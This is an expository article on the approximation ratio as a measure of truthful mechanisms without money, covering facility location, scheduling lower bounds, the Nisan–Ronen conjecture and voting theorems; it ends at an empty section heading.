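# The approximation ratio as a measure of truthful mechanisms without money

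## Truthful mechanisms without money and the definition of the ratio

Mechanism design, a field of economics and computer science, studies rules for making a joint decision when the people concerned hold the relevant facts privately. In a standard example, a town wants to place a library on a long street. It asks all residents where they live and uses a rule to choose a site from their answers. Each resident wants the library close to her own home, and under some rules she can bring it closer by giving a false address. Other rules give nobody a reason to lie, but if the town cannot pay or charge residents, these rules often miss the best site. The approximation ratio of a rule is the largest factor, over all possible sets of addresses, by which its result is worse than the best one.

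Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2009) began with this street in *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026) still treat it as the standard case in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost*.

### The street as a model

The residents are the agents, numbered from 1 to n. Agent i lives at a point xᵢ on a line, and x is the list of all their addresses. Only agent i knows xᵢ, and the address she reports to the town may be false. A mechanism is a rule that maps the agents' reports to an outcome, here the point y where the town builds the library. The cost to agent i is |y − xᵢ|, the distance from her true address to the library.

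The line can represent quantities other than position on a street. Procaccia and Tennenholtz use it for an income tax rate between 0% and 50%, with each voter located at her preferred rate. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) mentions classroom temperature.

The town also needs an objective to minimize, and most work on the problem uses one of two. The social cost is the sum of the agents' costs, and the maximum cost is the cost of the worst-off agent. The two can be smallest at different sites. If three residents live at 0, 1 and 5, the social cost is smallest at 1, where it equals 5, but the resident at 5 has to walk 4. The maximum cost is smallest at 2.5, halfway between the two ends, where nobody walks more than 2.5 but the social cost is 6.5. The optimum is the smallest value of the chosen objective when the true addresses are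 known and incentives are ignored, which here is 5 for the social cost and 2.5 for the maximum cost.

### Moving the midpoint

Suppose a town wants to minimize the longest distance any resident has to walk to the library, and builds it halfway between the leftmost and rightmost reported addresses. Two residents live at 0 and 1. If both report truthfully, the library goes at 1/2 and each walks 1/2, which is optimal.

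Now suppose the agent at 1 reports 2. The midpoint of 0 and 2 is 1, so the town builds the library at her address. Her cost falls from 1/2 to 0, and her neighbour's rises from 1/2 to 1. The maximum cost, measured from the true addresses, is now 1, twice the optimum, even though 1 is the best site for the reported addresses. The agent at 0 can respond by reporting −2, which moves the library back to 0, and the agent at 1 can then report 4. On an unbounded line, at least one of them can always gain by changing her report.

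A mechanism is truthful if no agent can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Economists usually say strategyproof, which means the same. Write f for the mechanism and x₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except agent i. The condition is

|f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ| ≤ |f(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ|

for every agent i, every true address xᵢ, every false address xᵢ′ and every x₋ᵢ. Both sides count the distance from the true address. One profitable lie at one set of addresses is enough to break the condition, so the example above already rules out the midpoint.

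Truthfulness alone is easy to get. A mechanism that always builds at agent 1's reported address is truthful, because agent 1 gets what she wants and nobody else has any influence. Building at the median of the reports is also truthful, because an agent can move the median only by reporting an address on the other side of it, which moves it away from her.

Truthfulness matters because a mechanism can only optimise for the preferences that agents report. If agents have reason to lie, the mechanism may still maximise something, but Brânzei and Procaccia (2014) point out in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* that it presumably does so for the wrong utility functions. They add that agents must also believe that truthful reporting is in their interest, and that checking this for an arbitrary mechanism is extremely hard. For deterministic facility location mechanisms written as decision trees, they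 give an algorithm that checks truthfulness in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the number of agents.

### Why the town does not simply pay

With payments, the town can get both truthful reports and the optimal site. Procaccia and Tennenholtz describe a scheme in which each agent pays the distance between the optimal site given all reports and the optimal site if her own report were left out. Without the agent at 1, the best site is 0. If she reports honestly, the library goes to 1/2, so she walks 1/2 and pays 1/2, for a total of 1. If she reports 2, the library goes to 1, so she walks nothing and pays 1, for the same total. No agent can gain by lying, because her walk plus her payment is never less than the distance from her address to the site chosen without her, and an honest report achieves that minimum. The loss that the ratio measures on this street therefore comes from the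 absence of payments as well as from private information.

Payments may still be ruled out on ethical or institutional grounds. Schummer and Vohra (2011), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, give political decisions and organ donation as examples, and US federal law restricts payments in both areas. Under the U.S. Code's *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023), anyone who pays a person to vote, not to vote or to support a candidate faces up to a year in prison, or two if the offence is wilful, and so does the person who accepts the money. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023), buying or selling a human organ for transplant carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. The section exempts paired donation, in which donors who are incompatible with their own patients give to each other's patients. These exchanges involve no payment for the organs,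 but they still have to collect information from people who could misstate it.

Roth (2007) writes in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, drawing on his experience designing such systems, that distaste for a transaction constrains a designer as much as technology or incentives do. Procaccia and Tennenholtz also give a more mundane reason to avoid money, because payments over the internet raise security and banking problems.

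### Lotteries and coalitions

A mechanism may also map the reports to a lottery over outcomes, and an agent's cost is then her expected distance. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) gives the standard definitions of two versions of truthfulness for auctions, and they carry over directly. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if no agent can improve her expected result by lying. It is universally truthful if it is a lottery over truthful deterministic mechanisms, so that an agent has no reason to lie even if she knows the result of the draw.

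Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery for the street shows the difference between truthfulness in expectation and universal truthfulness. It builds at the leftmost report with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4 and at the midpoint with probability 1/2. With agents at 0 and 1, the agent at 1 expects to walk 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2 if she reports honestly. If she reports 2, the possible sites are 0, 2 and 1, and she expects to walk 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2. Her expected gain from the midpoint equals her expected loss from the rightmost report. The mechanism is truthful in expectation, but it is not universally truthful, because an agent who knew that the draw had picked the midpoint could gain by lying. Choosing an agent at random and building at her reported address is universally truthful.

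Truthfulness in expectation is a weaker requirement than universal truthfulness, and it assumes that agents judge a lottery by its average result. It gives the designer more options because only expected results matter. For the maximum cost on the street, the lottery above has a ratio of 3/2, while Brânzei and Procaccia proved that no universally truthful lottery over countably many deterministic mechanisms can have a ratio below 2. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026), a paper on sharing out goods, also uses these options. It starts from a universally truthful mechanism and replaces its lottery with another that gives each agent each item with the same probability, but in which every possible draw is fair. The new mechanism is still truthful in expectation for agents who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values.

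Agents can also lie together. A mechanism is group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that every member gains. A stricter definition also forbids lies that help at least one member and leave the others no worse off. Procaccia and Tennenholtz use the weaker definition, arguing that without side payments, an agent who gains nothing has no reason to join a coalition.

Their own lottery passes the milder test, since no coalition can make all its members better off, but fails the stricter one because a coalition can help one member without making the others worse off. Suppose three agents live at 0, 1/2 and 1, and the outer two report 1/4 and 3/4. Each outer agent still expects to walk 1/2, but the middle agent's expected walk drops from 1/4 to 1/8.

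### The ratio

Let C(y, x) be the objective, social cost or maximum cost, when the library stands at y and the true addresses are x. Let OPT(x) be the smallest value that C can take over all sites. The approximation ratio of a truthful mechanism f is

ratio(f) = the maximum over all x of C(f(x), x) / OPT(x)

or, strictly, the supremum, since there may be no single worst input. It is at least 1, and a ratio of 2 is a promise that the result never costs more than twice the optimum. If all agents live at one address the optimum is 0 and the fraction has no meaning, so the condition is better read as C(f(x), x) ≤ α · OPT(x) for every x, with the ratio as the smallest α that works. In that form a finite ratio forces the mechanism to build at the common address when there is one.

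For a lottery, C is the expected value of the objective. For maximum cost, this means taking the maximum over agents first and then the expectation. Suppose two agents are at 0 and 1, and a fair coin decides which of their locations gets the facility. One agent always travels the full distance, so the expected maximum cost is 1, twice the optimum. Each agent's expected cost is only 1/2, so the lottery would look optimal if we measured the largest expected cost instead. Procaccia and Tennenholtz chose the expected maximum, the more demanding measure, as did Brânzei and Procaccia.

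In many problems agents receive benefits instead of costs, as when voters score candidates or agents attach values to items. The objective is then the social welfare, which is the sum of the agents' utilities. The optimum W* is the maximum welfare, and the ratio is the largest value of W*(x) / W(f(x), x). Some authors invert the fraction and take the smallest value of W(f(x), x) / W*(x), which is at most 1. Chekuri (2026) describes both conventions in *CS 583*, his lecture notes on approximation algorithms. A ratio of 2 under the first convention is 1/2 under the second, and either means the mechanism achieves at least half the optimal welfare.

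The difference can be confusing. Under random priority, agents take turns in random order and each takes the best item left. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, put its ratio on the order of 1/√n for n agents and n items. According to *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching* (2014), the same mechanism approximates the optimum within a factor of √(e·n) when each agent's values run from 0 to 1. The first ratio falls as n grows and the second rises, but both guarantees weaken at the same rate.

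An upper bound on the ratio for a problem is a ratio that some truthful mechanism achieves. To prove one, it is enough to give such a mechanism and show that it stays within the ratio on every input. A lower bound is a ratio that no truthful mechanism can beat, so its proof must cover every truthful mechanism, including undiscovered ones. When the two bounds are equal, they are tight and the best possible ratio is known. For placing one library to minimize the maximum cost, the tight bound is 2 for deterministic mechanisms and 3/2 for randomized ones.

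Under the inverted convention, where the ratio is at most 1, an upper bound is an impossibility result. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, found that for elections with three candidates and many voters, the best truthful mechanism that uses only the voters' rankings has a ratio between 0.616 and 0.641. A known mechanism achieves 0.616, and no mechanism of this kind can exceed 0.641. Taking reciprocals gives a range of about 1.56 to 1.62, where the larger figure is the achievable one.

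The term "approximation ratio" comes from the study of algorithms, where the usual obstacle is computing time. A typical lower bound in that field, as Chekuri explains, assumes that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. The lower bounds for truthful mechanisms need no such assumption. For example, the midpoint of a street is easy to find, but more computing power would not make choosing it truthful.

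The ratio compares a mechanism with the unconstrained optimum, which may be out of reach for every truthful mechanism, so a mechanism with a ratio of 2 may be the best truthful one. A manipulable rule can also miss the optimum when people misreport. The midpoint rule attains the optimum on honest reports, but in the example above a single lie left the town with twice the optimal cost. Range voting, which elects the candidate with the highest total score, has a ratio of exactly 1 by construction, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note, but it is not truthful.

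The ratio is a maximum over all inputs, however unlikely, so a single bad input can determine it. For the maximum cost, building at the leftmost report and building at the median both have a ratio of 2. The leftmost report gives exactly twice the optimum whenever the agents are not all at the same location. The median also gives twice the optimum for agents at 0, 0 and 1, but it gives the optimum for agents at 0, 1/2 and 1.

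## How the ratio became the usual measure

The approximation ratio comes from work on early parallel computers, in which several identical processors share a set of tasks and some tasks cannot start until others have finished. A simple way to run the tasks is to list them and have each free processor take the first one that is ready to start. Under this rule, adding a processor or shortening the tasks sometimes makes the whole set finish later. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, worked out how much later it can finish.

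The order of the list also affects the finishing time. Suppose two processors have three tasks that last 1, 1 and 2 hours. If the long task is first or second on the list, the processors finish after 2 hours. If it is last, it starts only after the short tasks end, and the processors finish after 3 hours. Graham proved that with n processors one list can never take more than 2 − 1/n times as long as another. For two processors the bound is 3/2, which this example reaches.

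The proof counts idle time. The finishing time multiplied by n equals the total work plus the total idle time. The total work is at most n times the best finishing time, since the best schedule has to fit the same work onto n processors. Whenever a processor is idle, another is working on a task from one particular chain, in which each task has to wait for the one before it. Every schedule must run that chain in sequence, so the chain takes no longer than the best finishing time. At most n − 1 processors are idle at once, so the total idle time is at most n − 1 times the best finishing time. Adding the two bounds and dividing by n shows that the finishing time is at most 1 + (n − 1)/n, or 2 − 1/n, times the best.

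Graham's bound is a ratio relative to the best list, and it holds for every possible set of tasks. Mechanism designers later adopted all three features. Graham ended by asking how typical the worst examples are, and remarked that hardly anyone had studied the question.

In the 1970s the theory of NP-hardness gave the ratio its main use. A problem is NP-hard if a fast exact algorithm for it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. For such a problem, a designer can settle for a fast algorithm with a proven ratio. The ratio then measures how much worse the solution can be because computing time is limited. Lawler, Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan surveyed scheduling and used complexity theory to interpret both its exact and its approximate algorithms. If each task can take a different time on each machine, a fast algorithm gets within a factor of 2 of the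 optimum, but guaranteeing a factor below 3/2 is NP-hard.

### Scheduling on machines with owners

In 1999 Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen used the ratio to measure how much worse the outcome can be when a mechanism must be truthful. In the journal version, *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001), they considered computers on the internet that belong to different owners, who will follow a protocol only if it serves them.

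Their main example is again a scheduling problem. There are n machines, each with its own owner, and machine i needs time tᵢⱼ for task j. Only the machine's owner knows these times. The mechanism assigns the tasks and pays the owners, and each owner wants to maximize her payment minus her machine's working time. The objective is to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes.

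Nisan and Ronen's mechanism gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it, and pays the owner the second-shortest reported time. It is truthful because an owner who overstates her time may lose a task that would have paid more than it cost her, and one who understates it may win a task that pays less than it costs her. Its makespan is at most the sum of the shortest times, and the optimum is at least that sum divided by the number of machines, n, so its ratio is at most n. The ratio can come close to n. If each of n tasks takes 1 hour on the first machine and 1.01 hours on every other, the first machine gets them all and works for n hours, while giving each machine one task would take 1.01 hours.

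They also proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below 2. Suppose two machines need 1 hour for every task, and the mechanism gives machine 2 four tasks and machine 1 no more than four. Now suppose machine 1 needs almost no time for the tasks it already has and slightly more than an hour for each of the other four. Owner 1's payment for any set of tasks can depend only on owner 2's report, because otherwise owner 1 would report whatever paid best. She still prefers her original set, by a wider margin than before, so a truthful mechanism must keep the same assignment. Machine 2 then works for 4 hours, although moving two of its tasks to machine 1 would finish everything in about 2. The same argument works for any even number of tasks on machine 2, and an odd number needs one more step.

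Nisan and Ronen conjectured that the true bound was n, which would mean that no mechanism could improve on their simple one. They proved this for two restricted classes of mechanisms, including those whose payment for a set of tasks is the sum of the payments for each task. They also described two ways around the limit. With two machines, a mechanism that tosses a coin for each task to decide which machine to favour has a ratio of 7/4. If the mechanism can observe how long each machine really takes and pay afterwards, it can be truthful and reach the optimum.

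### The conjecture today

Over two decades, the proven lower bound rose only from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and then 3. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2020) raised it to √(n−1), which grows with the number of machines, n. Like the lower bounds for the street, this one holds for any running time. With unlimited time, an algorithm that need not be truthful can achieve a ratio of 1 on this problem.

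The same three researchers then proved the conjecture in full. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) uses inputs in which only two machines can do each task in reasonable time. In the decisive input, a central machine shares one task with each of the other n − 1 machines and has one more task of its own. Each of the other machines could do its shared task in time z. For every truthful mechanism with a ratio of at most n, there is an input of this kind in which the central machine gets all the shared tasks, which take it about (n − 1)z in total. Its own task adds z, so it works for about nz. If the other machines had done the shared tasks, everything would have been finished by about z.

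Until 2026, the best lower bound for lotteries was 2 − 1/n, so a lottery could still have had a constant ratio for any number of machines. In September 2026, *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues) ruled this out for universally truthful lotteries over a countable set of mechanisms, with a lower bound of about 0.085(n − 1).

In November two groups raised the bound to (n + 1)/2 and extended it to every mechanism that is truthful in expectation. Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues developed their proof in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) with AI models, mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT 6. Wang, Xu and Zhang proved the bound in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) by studying how much the assignment of one job can depend on which other jobs are present.

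Both proofs treat the probability that a machine gets a task as the share of the task it receives. This turns any lottery into a truthful mechanism that splits tasks, with a makespan no larger than the lottery's expected makespan, so a lower bound for splitting also holds for lotteries. In the first group's version, the central machine keeps almost half of the shared work. Its own task brings its load to almost 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 times the optimum.

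Known mechanisms come close to this bound. One mechanism that is truthful in expectation has a ratio of (n + 5)/2, and Anastasiadis and colleagues constructed a universally truthful one whose ratio is n/2 plus a term that grows more slowly than n. With 100 machines, the best deterministic ratio is 100, and the best ratio under truthfulness in expectation is between 50.5 and 52.5. Randomization roughly halves the ratio, which still grows in proportion to the number of machines.

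All of these results allow payments. Nisan and Ronen included payments in their definition of a mechanism, and most computer scientists who followed them did the same.

### Judging mechanisms without money

Economists had studied truthful mechanisms without money for decades, but they seldom asked how far an outcome fell short of the best one. According to Procaccia and Tennenholtz, economists typically judged an outcome by properties it either has or lacks. The standard property is Pareto efficiency, which means that no other outcome is at least as good for everyone and strictly better for someone.

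Many sites on the street are Pareto efficient. Suppose one resident lives at 0 and ninety-nine live at 1. Building at the leftmost report puts the library at 0, and building at the median puts it at 1. Both sites are Pareto efficient, because moving the library away from either one would hurt whoever lives there. Both rules are also truthful, but the residents walk a total of 99 under the leftmost rule and 1 under the median. Pareto efficiency does not distinguish the two rules, while a ratio for the social cost does. However, Pareto efficiency has the advantage of requiring only each resident's own preferences, without adding one person's walk to another's.

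Economists could also often describe every truthful mechanism for a problem. Chan and colleagues credit Hervé Moulin with doing this for preferences like those on the street, where each person has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. A designer can search such a description for mechanisms with the desired properties, but still needs a way to choose if several have them.

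Researchers in operations research measured the loss from choosing a site by voting. A Condorcet point is a site such that no more than half of the voters prefer any other single site. On a street it is the median, which also minimizes the total distance, but on a road network a Condorcet point may not minimize the total distance. Suppose ten people live at a crossroads A, and twelve mile-long roads run from A to another crossroads B, with one person living halfway along each. The residents' distances to a library total 6 miles if it is at A and 16 miles if it is at B, yet B is a Condorcet point. Only the ten people at A prefer A to B, because the other twelve live equally far from both. At most 11 of the 22 voters prefer a site along a road to B, namely the ten at A and the one who lives on that road.

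The ratio here is 16/6, or about 2.7, and it approaches 3 as the numbers at A and on the roads grow together. Huang and Menezes (2015) cite 3 as the established bound for networks and found that the ratio stays below 2 on the plane. A Condorcet point need not exist, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *How bad can a voting location be* therefore extended the research that Pierre Hansen and Jacques-François Thisse began in 1981 to the site whose strongest rival attracts the fewest voters. These researchers used a ratio to compare outcomes with an optimum, without payments, but they were describing what a vote would produce and did not ask whether voters would report their addresses honestly.

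Procaccia and Tennenholtz trace their approach to work by Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia, presented in 2008, on learning from data that interested parties supply. A learner fits a function to labelled examples, and each agent cares only about how well the function fits her own examples. In the simplest case the function is a single number, chosen to minimize the total distance to all labels. Suppose one agent holds the labels 0, 0 and 1, and another holds 1 and 1. The best number is 1, at a total distance of 2. If the first agent reports her third label as 0, the learner picks 0. Her own distance falls from 2 to 1, and the total rises from 2 to 3. This problem is the same as the street example, except that each resident has several addresses.

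### Approximation as a way to get truthfulness

Procaccia and Tennenholtz turned these pieces into a general programme. Their draft became public in November 2008, followed by the conference paper in 2009 and the journal version in 2013. They proposed giving up the optimal outcome to get truthful reports without payments, and using the approximation ratio to measure how far the result fell short of the optimum.

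Until then, approximation had mostly made truthfulness harder to achieve. In an auction where bidders want bundles of goods, a standard payment scheme makes honest bidding optimal, but only if the auctioneer finds the exact best allocation, which may take too long to compute. Using the same payments with a fast approximate allocation generally gives bidders a reason to lie, so designers had to build special algorithms and payments together. Scheduling on unrelated machines was the main problem in which truthfulness itself ruled out the optimum. Placing a library to minimize the longest walk differs from both problems, because the best site is trivial to compute and a mechanism with payments can choose it truthfully.

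| Problem | Computing the optimum | Truthful mechanism that reaches it | What approximation is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions of bundles | Hard | Yes, with payments | Saving computing time |
| Scheduling on unrelated machines | Hard | None, even with payments | Truthfulness, and computing time as well |
| One library, maximum cost | Easy | Yes with payments, none without | Truthfulness without payments |

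Procaccia and Tennenholtz wrote separate introductions to "Approximate Mechanism Design without Money" for computer scientists and economists, because they expected each group to find a different part of it new. Computer scientists already knew truthful approximation mechanisms, but nearly all of those used payments, so the new part was doing without money. Approximation was new to economists, who already knew mechanisms without money but had no numerical objective to approximate.

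The programme needs a problem that has reasonable truthful mechanisms. The main obstacle is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It holds that if voters may rank three or more candidates in any order, and every candidate can win, the only deterministic truthful mechanism is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Procaccia and Tennenholtz avoided this obstacle by choosing highly structured problems, such as placing a facility on a street.

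They used the ratio in its standard multiplicative sense. Their argument requires some numerical measure of the loss, and an additive error, the largest difference between a mechanism's result and the optimum, would also have met that requirement. They took the quotient and the worst-case approach from the algorithms literature.

### Matching, items, votes and kidneys

Other researchers soon applied the programme to problems that don't involve streets. In *Truthful Assignment without Money*, Dughmi and Ghosh (2010) studied how to assign jobs to machines. The value of each job on each machine is public, but only the job's owner knows which machines can run it, and she can hide that a machine would work.

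Suppose job 1 is worth 1.1 on machine A and 1 on machine B, and job 2 is worth 1 and can run only on A. Each machine takes one job. The best assignment puts job 1 on B and job 2 on A, for a total of 2. If the owner of job 1 hides that job 1 can run on B, the best assignment based on the reports puts job 1 on A and leaves job 2 out. The owner gains 0.1 and the total falls to 1.1. Dughmi and Ghosh proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism for this matching problem has a ratio below 2, and gave one that achieves 2.

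Their results also separate the two reasons for approximating. If every match is worth the same, a mechanism that finds the largest matching and breaks ties in a fixed way is truthful, so there is no loss. If jobs have different sizes, machines have limited capacity and each job is worth the same wherever it runs, the optimum is again truthful but NP-hard to compute. The factor of 2 in their mechanism for that problem comes from the limit on computing time, while the factor of 2 in the matching example comes from requiring truthfulness.

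By the time the journal version appeared, Procaccia and Tennenholtz could list several more applications:

- In the allocation of items, agents report how much they value each item, and the objective is the social welfare.
- In approval voting among peers, as in a social network, the members approve one another and the mechanism selects a fixed number of them. Each member wants to be selected and might withhold approval from a rival. The objective is the number of approvals that the selected members receive.
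- In matching, each agent controls several participants and may hide some of them. Kidney exchange between hospitals fits this description. If two of a hospital's patient–donor pairs could help each other, and the exchange would match only one of them with an outside pair, the hospital does better by hiding both and performing the two transplants itself.
- Scheduling returned as well, with Nisan and Ronen's machines but without the payments.

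Research on facility location kept growing. The survey by Chan and colleagues covers facilities that residents want as far away as possible, such as waste sites, and agents who care about only some of the facilities.

### Why voting theorists needed a measure

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen gave a reason for using the ratio in voting that does not depend on its record in computer science. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only truthful deterministic mechanisms are dictatorships, but lotteries offer far more choice. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that the truthful mechanisms that use only voters' rankings are exactly the lotteries over two kinds of rule. One kind depends only on a single fixed voter's ballot, and the other can elect only one of two fixed candidates. Examples of such lotteries include electing the favourite of a random voter and holding a majority vote between two candidates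 drawn at random.

Some economists took this as good news, since many of these lotteries look reasonable. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen knew of no measure in social choice theory, the economic study of collective decisions, that could rank the lotteries or identify the best one. They adopted the worst-case ratio because it does both. Its rankings can be surprising. With many candidates and enough voters, a majority vote between two randomly chosen candidates has a worse ratio than picking the winner at random without looking at the votes.

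The objective behind the ratio was harder to justify. With payments, agents' utilities are measured in dollars and can be added. Voters' utilities have no common unit, so Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen scaled each voter's utilities to run from 0 for the least preferred candidate to 1 for the favourite, then added them. They conceded that this is arguably ad hoc, but defended it by noting that range voting is meant to maximize the same sum.

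## Why truthfulness and optimisation conflict when placing one facility

Voters in an election can have preferences that residents of a street cannot, and this difference determines which truthful rules are available. Suppose five voters each name one of the candidates A, B and C, and ties go to the candidate who comes first alphabetically. Two name A, two name B and one names C, so A wins. If the voter who named C prefers B to A, she does better by naming B, who then wins by three votes to two.

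Every other way of counting the ballots without using chance has the same weakness in some elections, unless it is a dictatorship or allows at most two candidates ever to win. This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) derives it from a more general theorem about games.

Allowing lotteries makes more truthful rules possible, but Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, judged these lotteries "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. If there are at least three candidates, and a candidate can never win when every voter prefers the same other candidate, the only truthful rules are lotteries over dictators, such as drawing one ballot at random and electing its favourite.

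These lotteries miss compromises. Suppose one voter values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, and another values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. A random ballot elects A or B, for a total utility of 1, while C would give 1.8. Gibbard also proved that if voters must never unanimously prefer another lottery to the one the rule gives them, the only truthful rule left is an outright dictatorship.

The 1977 theorem depends on a strict definition of truthfulness, which counts a lie as profitable if it raises the voter's expected utility for at least one set of utilities that fits her ranking. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count a lie as profitable only if it does so for every such set, and many more rules are truthful by this definition. One of them elects the candidate who beats every other by majority, and draws a winner uniformly at random if no such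 candidate exists. A voter with certain utilities can still gain by lying under this rule, so it is not truthful in expectation.

### Single-peaked preferences

Both of Gibbard's theorems assume that voters may rank the candidates in any order, but residents of a street do not rank sites in every possible order. If the possible sites are left, middle and right, a resident whose favourite is the left site prefers the middle site to the right one. Nobody ranks the middle site last, so only four of the six rankings can occur.

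Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Each person has a favourite point and prefers the nearer of any two points on the same side of it. A University of Edinburgh lecture, *(Approximate) Mechanism Design on Restricted Domains* (2026), gives the example of a thermostat. Someone whose ideal temperature is 20 degrees prefers 25 to 30 and 15 to 10, but may prefer 15 to 25 or 25 to 15.

Under a truthful rule, nobody can gain by lying, whatever their preferences, and single-peakedness leaves fewer preferences to check. It also rules out majority cycles. Suppose B is between A and C, and a majority prefers A to B. Nobody ranks B last of the three, so everyone in that majority prefers B to C and therefore A to C. No majority can then prefer C to A. Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948 as a setting in which some option always wins every majority comparison, and on a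 street that option is the median address.

The median belongs to a family of truthful rules that place the library at the kth report from the left, where k is chosen in advance. With k = 1 the library goes to the leftmost address, and with k = n to the rightmost. Statisticians call this kth report the kth order statistic.

No coalition can gain under these rules. A coalition can move the site to the right only if at least one member who lives at the site or to its left reports an address to its right. The site then moves away from her, so she loses. The same argument applies to moves to the left. Since every move makes some member worse off, these rules also satisfy the stricter version of group strategyproofness.

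Hervé Moulin found the general form of such rules in 1980. The town adds n − 1 fixed ballots, y₁ to yₙ₋₁, to the n reports and builds at the median of them all:

f(x) = median(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For single-peaked preferences, these are exactly the truthful rules that treat all residents alike and can choose any site. A similar but more complicated formula covers rules that may give some residents more influence than others.

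The positions of the fixed ballots determine the rule. With three residents and both fixed ballots at the far left, the median of the five numbers is the leftmost resident's address. If all the fixed ballots are at the town hall, the library goes to the town hall whenever residents live on both sides of it. Otherwise it goes to the address nearest the town hall.

Moulin's rules are truthful for every single-peaked preference, including that of a resident who minds walking uphill more than downhill. If only distance matters, two sites equally far from a resident are equally good for her. *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) showed that additional rules are truthful in this narrower setting.

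For example, suppose a lake covers the street between 0 and 1, and the town builds the library at the median report, or on the nearer shore if the median falls in the lake. If residents care only about distance, nobody can gain by lying, because a resident can only move the median further from her own address, which never brings the library closer to her. But if the only resident lives on a boat at 0.4 and prefers walking to 1 even though 0 is closer, she can report 0.9 and get the library at 1. A lower bound for distance costs has to cover rules like this one as well as Moulin's, so the proofs below rely only on the definition of truthfulness.

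### The median and the social cost

Placing the library at the median is truthful and also minimises the social cost. Suppose the leftmost resident is paired with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. The distances that the two residents in a pair walk add up to at least the distance between their homes, and to exactly that distance if the library stands between them. The median lies between the homes of every pair. If the number of residents is odd, the one left over lives at the median and has no distance to walk. No other site can have a smaller total, so the median has a ratio of 1.

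With an even number of residents, every site between the two middle addresses minimizes the total distance. The town can always build at the left one of those two addresses, or at whichever site between them is closest to the town hall, and both rules are truthful. Building halfway between them also minimizes the total, but with only two residents that is the midpoint rule, which either resident can manipulate.

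### The lower bound of 2 for the maximum cost

Let D be the distance between the leftmost and rightmost residents. Wherever the library goes, one of these two walks at least D/2, and if it goes at the midpoint, nobody walks further than that. If the library goes anywhere at or between their locations, nobody walks more than D. Any rule that always builds in this range therefore has a ratio of at most 2. These rules include all the order statistics, a dictatorship and the town hall rule.

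Placing the library at the kth report from the left, for any fixed k, gives an approximation ratio no better than 2. If k < n, suppose k residents live at 0 and the rest at 1. The kth report is then 0, so the residents at 1 walk the full distance, twice as far as they would to a library at the midpoint. If k = n, the library is always at the rightmost report, which gives the same ratio when residents live at both ends. All these rules have the same approximation ratio, although on a street of fixed length the town hall rule and the median differ in additive error.

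Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic truthful rule has a ratio below 2. Suppose such a rule builds the facility at y when two residents report locations 0 and 1. If y is not strictly between 0 and 1, one resident walks at least 1. The longest walk could have been 1/2, so the ratio is at least 2.

Suppose instead that y lies between them, say at 0.6. The longest walk is then 0.6, or 1.2 times the optimum. But consider a town whose residents live at 0 and 0.6. If the resident at 0.6 reports 1, the reports are again 0 and 1, so the town builds at 0.6, which is her home. A truthful rule must therefore also build there when she reports 0.6, or she would gain by lying. The resident at 0 then walks 0.6, whereas building at the midpoint would make both walk 0.3, so the ratio is 2.

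The same argument works for any y between 0 and 1. Procaccia and Tennenholtz write the site as 1/2 + ε, so their two inputs are (0, 1) and (0, 1/2 + ε). The proof extends to more residents if all the others are at 0 in both inputs.

In the University of Edinburgh lecture's proof, a group of residents starts at each end, and the right-hand group moves to the library's chosen site one person at a time. If the library moved in response, the resident who had just moved could bring it back to her new home by reporting her old address, so a truthful mechanism must leave it where it is. Once the whole group has moved, the library is at one extreme of the residents' locations and the approximation ratio is 2.

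A truthful rule can be optimal on some inputs. If the town hall is at 1/2, the town hall rule builds there for residents at 0 and 1, which is the best site. For residents at 0 and 1/2, it also builds at 1/2, where the longest walk is twice the optimum. The designer can choose which input the rule handles badly, but every truthful rule has at least one such input.

### A lottery with a ratio of 3/2

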